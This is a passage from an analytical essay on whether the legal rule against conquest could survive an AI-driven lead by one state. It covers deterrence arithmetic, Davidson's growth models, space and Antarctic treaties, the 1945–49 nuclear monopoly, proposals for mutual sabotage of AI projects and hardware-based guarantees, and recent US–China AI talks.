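If the chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.9, an attack goes from an expected loss to a large expected gain, even though the value of the land, the possible loss and the penalty stay the same. At even odds, any penalty above 1 is enough to deter the attack. At 0.9, other states would have to impose a penalty above 8.2, which is more than four-fifths of the land's value. The rule could therefore fail to deter conquest even if it kept all the support it has now.

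Conquest could also become worthwhile without a dramatic breakthrough. In the third row, each change alone would leave the result below zero, but together they raise it above zero. Governments watching for one decisive weapon could miss such a shift. Where AI helps the defender, conquest is less worthwhile than before even if the land has doubled in value, so a rush for minerals need not lead to more invasions.

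Governments have to guess p, and AI may make their guesses worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of pervasive uncertainty about the balance of power. Russia misjudged that balance in February 2022, when it sent its army towards Kyiv expecting to win within days. The paper also warns of fear of being overtaken. This fear can make even an attack with a negative score attractive, because the formula assumes that the status quo is worth zero. If a government expects a rival's AI to leave it 5 points worse off within a few years, and thinks that seizing a strategic territory now would prevent this, an attack that scores −2 is the better choice.

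## Could the rule survive if one state pulled far ahead?

The rule against conquest does not help a government that fears a rival's AI, because overtaking another state is lawful. A country could acquire most of the world's wealth by inventing, building and trading without violating Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, as long as it neither used nor threatened force. Other states would need the rule most after that, when no coalition could enforce it against that country.

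### How quickly a lead could grow

Suppose one state produces a quarter of the world's output, roughly the American share today, and AI lets it grow by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. Its output starts at a third of everyone else's combined, and that ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The leader's output equals everyone else's once the ratio has tripled, which takes about five years. To produce 90 per cent of world output, it must make nine times as much as the others combined, so the ratio must rise twenty-seven-fold.

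| Leader's growth | Others' growth | Leader equals all others combined | Leader has 90% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 3% a year | after 5 years | after 14 years |
| 30% a year | 20% a year | after 14 years | after 41 years |
| 10% a year | 3% a year | after 17 years | after 50 years |

In this example, fourteen years of 3 per cent growth make the other countries about 50 per cent richer. But if the leader then spent 1 per cent of its output on its armed forces, the others would together have to spend 9 per cent of theirs to match it.

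Growth of 30 per cent a year is an extreme assumption. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) used that rate for the world as a whole as his threshold for "explosive" growth, and noted that income per person in the leading economies had grown at a steady rate for 150 years. China grew by about 10 per cent a year for three decades, but it was catching up with richer countries, and no leading economy has come close to that rate.

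Davidson returned to the subject in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in power so large that its holder could dominate all others if it chose. Davidson asks whether a country could gain one through growth alone, without aggression.

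He argues that a country today cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but that it could with AI and robots that do all human work. These new workers would produce more output, which could be used to build still more of them, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. In his simplest version, output follows Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output, t the number of years and k the strength of the feedback. If one country's economy is twice the size of another's, and k is set so that the larger starts by growing 3 per cent a year, the smaller starts at 1.5 per cent. The larger economy is three and a half times the size of the smaller after twenty years and eleven times after thirty.

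Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow as a unit. If the United States had a quarter of world output and the other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, which the United States and its allies together already have. For the United States alone, he cites Britain, whose share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would give America about 70 per cent. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's could go from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives roughly his figure.

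### Can a leader keep its technology to itself?

The objection to his own argument that Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader. Rivals can train their models on the outputs of models the leader sells, take apart robots they have bought, or hire spies. American firms would also want to sell abroad. In one of his examples, American AI systems tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories, so those robots and the ones they go on to build are in Germany. He thinks a leader could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology spreading, and he is unsure whether any government would attempt this. An alliance might do it by extending the present limits on chip exports, or a small group might do it after seizing control of the leading state.

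A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that once AI systems do the research, no human will know the secrets, so spies will have nobody to recruit. Even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else, provided that nobody attacked or embargoed it. History gives some evidence that lagging countries can stay behind. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, although the inventions of the Industrial Revolution reached Mali long ago. But Japan, South Korea and China caught up fast, and the states that matter most as rivals or victims of a leader include several that have shown they can copy well.

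Another objection resembles the argument that an order without a rule against conquest ends with one ruler. If fifty-one of a hundred equal parties formed a bloc and left the other forty-nine behind, twenty-six of the fifty-one could then do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and the process could repeat. Parties that foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson replies that a common ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government can stop its own provinces from breaking away. States have never agreed to anything like a ban on outgrowing one another, and it is hard to see how they could word one.

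Wealth on this scale would also let a leader gain territory lawfully, since the rule permits transfers by consent. The United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867. Offering each of Greenland's 57,000 or so inhabitants ten million dollars would cost it about 570 billion dollars, which is roughly 2 per cent of its annual output today but would be 0.05 per cent after fourteen years of 30 per cent annual growth. The islanders could still refuse, but the leader could then threaten to stop trading with them. The International Court of Justice did not regard it as unlawful intervention when the United States stopped trading with Nicaragua.

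### Places nobody owns

Davidson also argues that a country could prolong its lead by claiming resources that have no owner. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy falls on the earth, and a country that used a temporary lead to collect much of the rest could stay ahead after others had copied its technology. He is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of the unclaimed resources. But a country with 90 per cent might make its lead permanent by taking only a proportional share.

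The rule against conquest protects land that some state already holds. If a state took the Moon, there would be no victim to resist in self-defence or ask others for help, so governments have dealt with unowned places in separate treaties.

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. More than 110 states have joined, including every major space power. When American astronauts planted a flag on the Moon in 1969, Congress declared that this was not a claim of sovereignty. In 1976 several equatorial countries claimed the parts of the orbit used by communications satellites that lie above their territory, and other governments ignored the claims.

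The Outer Space Treaty has a clean record, but no state has yet had much to gain by breaking it. The treaty also leaves a large gap, because it forbids states to own the Moon but lets them use it. Since 2015 American law has allowed companies to own what they mine in space, and some sixty governments have signed the Artemis Accords, under which extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. Article II does not limit how much sunlight one country may collect. Article I requires that exploration and use benefit all countries, but it does not specify how. A party can also leave on a year's notice, although many lawyers think the ban on appropriation has become customary law and would still bind it.

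The seven states that claim parts of Antarctica did so before the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, and the Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlap. Under Article IV, nothing a state does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new one. The treaty also bans military activity and lets the parties inspect one another's stations. It survived the 1982 war between Argentina and Britain over the Falklands. Both states remained members, and the fighting stayed north of the treaty area. A separate agreement bans mining, but from 2048 any of the treaty's voting members can ask for a conference to review that ban.

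The deep seabed suggests how a strong state might treat such arrangements once minerals become valuable. Under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state may own the seabed beyond national limits, and an international authority licenses mining there. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in those waters. The United States did not claim sovereignty over the seabed and did not need to in order to issue the permits.

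### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was once far ahead of every other state. From August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, it alone had nuclear weapons, and at the start of that period it produced perhaps half of the world's manufactured goods. It annexed no independent state. In 1946 it gave independence to the Philippines, its largest colony, as it had promised before the war, and in return obtained long leases on military bases there. But it kept control of the Pacific islands it had taken from Japan, administering them as a UN trust territory under special terms of its own.

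Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear advantage while it lasted. Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued repeatedly for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He later denied this, then partly admitted it. Churchill privately pressed Americans to force a showdown before Stalin had the bomb. As late as August 1950 the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned his remarks within a day.

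*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Pentagon's archives, suggests that this advice never got a serious hearing partly because the diplomat George Kennan had persuaded officials that Stalin was much less of a gambler than Hitler. According to the study, the most important reason was probably Americans' strong moral aversion to starting a war. This is consistent with NSC-68, an April 1950 policy paper for Truman, which rejected a surprise attack because most Americans would find it repugnant.

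But according to the same paper, an attack would probably not make Moscow surrender. The American stockpile held about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about fifty the next year, few aircraft could deliver them, and the Red Army could have overrun much of Western Europe in reply. So Truman had a practical reason for restraint as well as a moral one, and the record doesn't show which he would have followed if they had conflicted. A state that pulled far ahead through AI might be able to win quickly and with few losses, which would leave only the moral reason for restraint.

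The American nuclear monopoly did not make the Soviet Union docile either. Stalin backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and cut the land routes to West Berlin that June. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of a book by the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, he was sure that the Americans meant to use the bomb to defeat socialism, and he would stop at nothing to build his own. Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation, but it became politically impossible once the public learned of Soviet atomic spies. A government with a large lead may be restrained and still frighten its rivals into desperate measures, because they cannot be certain of its restraint.

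### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into a monopoly on power. The rival could use its system to dominate everyone, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore spy on the rival, then covertly sabotage the training of its model, and as a last resort attack its power plants and data centres. Expecting this, no government would try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it is already taking shape. To keep it stable, they recommend clear warnings about what would trigger each step, data centres far from cities, and enough openness about those data centres that nobody attacks by mistake.

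Critics have concentrated on whether governments could detect the danger in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but progress in AI may come from a better algorithm that causes no visible change at a data centre. If rivals detected a bid for dominance half the time, and their sabotage then worked half the time, they would fail to stop three bids in four. If both odds were nine in ten, they would fail to stop about one in five.

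According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such deterrence also requires that the forbidden activity be clear and possible to monitor, that the deterring state be able and willing to carry out its threat, and that the other side weigh costs and benefits as expected. The paper also asks whether sabotage would work more than once and whether governments could prepare it soon enough. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that an older plan for enforcing an AI treaty by airstrike assumes a recognisable stage of progress at which an attack would still prevent smarter-than-human systems. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

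AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that superintelligence would push states towards conflict whether or not anyone adopted the proposal. Capable countries would threaten sabotage anyway, so it's better that they do it under rules they all understand. This is a fair answer to people who blame the proposal for the danger, but it doesn't show that the threats would work.

Bombing a data centre in a country that has attacked nobody also breaches Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying it had to act before Iraq could build a bomb, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Deterrence by sabotage would protect the independence of states by threatening force that the Charter forbids, and a government that had grown used to striking rivals' laboratories would be less restrained in using force.

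### Promises built into chips

A leading state might prefer to reassure the others. Davidson mentions that the United States could perhaps commit itself credibly to respecting other countries' sovereignty while it expanded into space. Nobody could punish the leader for breaking a written promise, so some researchers want to build the promise into hardware.

In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues described "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Each AI chip would carry a secure processor that checks the chip's work and refuses any that breaks agreed rules, inside a casing that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Changing the rules would need digital signatures from all the governments concerned. The rules could limit the size of a training run, which a processor can measure fairly easily. A promise that a state's AI will not help to invade others, or to find and destroy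 the submarines their nuclear deterrents depend on, is much harder to check, because a chip's calculations look the same whatever they are for. The parties could get round this by examining models together, approving those they are satisfied will refuse such tasks, and letting the chips run only approved models.

This could be the most valuable promise for nuclear-armed states. A country with a hundredth of the leader's output can still deter it with a few missiles that survive a first strike. AI that located those missiles would remove that protection.

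This approach has clear weaknesses. Millions of chips already exist without such devices. A state that owns the chips has years to work out how to defeat the casing, and a state that makes its own can leave the device out. The rules would also need trusted judges, and whoever controlled the signatures would control much of the world's computing.

A leader also has less reason to accept any of this the longer it waits. Suppose two rivals each think they have an even chance of winning a race, the winner's position is worth 90 and the loser's 10, and each loses 10 by racing. Racing is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 − 10, or 40, so both prefer an agreement that gives each of them 50. Once one side thinks its chance of winning is 80 per cent, racing is worth 64 to it, and it refuses the equal split. Such agreements are easiest to make while nobody knows who will be ahead. The Outer Space Treaty came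 two years before anyone had stood on the Moon. The United States already had the bomb when it offered in 1946 to place atomic energy under international control, and it proposed to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the talks failed.

Signing a treaty before one state pulls ahead does not guarantee that it will last. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, by then roughly equal in nuclear weapons, agreed by treaty not to build nationwide missile defences, so that each would remain exposed to the other's retaliation. Thirty years later the Soviet Union was gone and the United States was far stronger than Russia. The United States left the treaty after giving six months' notice, and Russia could do little except object.

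### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two states most likely to lead in AI, have started to talk about it, but neither has offered to limit its lead. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two sides held the first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington that month, and the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except for the name of the technology, and both promise another exchange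 in or by November. The summit produced no formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November meeting that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved, and that this would not affect the competition between them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese account said Xi asked both countries to keep AI under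 human control, but it did not mention military systems, according to a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, and neither seems to have published an account of a separate session of the dialogue in November.

The understanding on human control would do little to stop a conquest, since a human can order one. A declaration by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders in Shenzhen may matter more. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Those talks could eventually cover AI that threatens nuclear deterrents, though the newspaper called three-way arms negotiations unrealistic while China's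 arsenal is so much smaller than the others'.

Meanwhile each country is trying to get ahead. Three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese firms renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. On his return, Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins SI wins". In October he had set up a federal unit whose job, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), is to keep America in the lead. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and presents American dominance as the goal. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

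### With nobody left to punish it

A state that had pulled far ahead might keep the rule because it had little to gain from conquest. Suppose it produces 90 units of output to everyone else's 10 and is growing by 30 per cent a year. A war that delayed its growth by six months would reduce its output by about 11 units, more than it could gain by annexing every other country. It could buy the minerals it wanted, and some of its neighbours would still have nuclear weapons. Its citizens would have grown up thinking of conquest as a crime, as Americans had in 1945, and its companies would still want other governments to respect their contracts and property titles. After 1945 the United States found bases, markets and allies more useful than annexed territory, and a richer leader would need land even less.

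A pessimist can start from the would-be conqueror's calculation, p × V − (1 − p) × L − S. For a state far ahead of the others, the chance of success p is close to one and the penalty S is close to zero, so any land worth more than the trouble of taking it is worth taking. Rulers have wanted land for glory, for security or to reunite a people, as well as for economic gain. Industrial Europe had such a lead over Africa and much of Asia in the nineteenth century and conquered most of both. The rule did not yet protect those peoples, but it did cover Greenland in January 2026, when the president of the United States, the strongest state, threatened to take the island anyway.

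The rule also becomes more likely to fail the longer one state stays far ahead. If one government in twenty would conquer when it safely could, the chance that at least one of ten successive governments would do so is about 40 per cent. Every government of the leading state has to show restraint, and a successful conquest may be permanent.

The two cases agree on most facts about power but disagree about whether the leading state's own interests, institutions and convictions would keep restraining it after other states no longer could. If the rule is only a modus vivendi, they would not. The optimist's evidence comes mostly from a democracy whose voters, generals and officials could object to a war, as they did in 1950. But Davidson thinks one way a country might outgrow the world is for a small group to seize power and run the government and the economy with obedient AI systems, in which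 case the group would not need to persuade voters, soldiers or civil servants.
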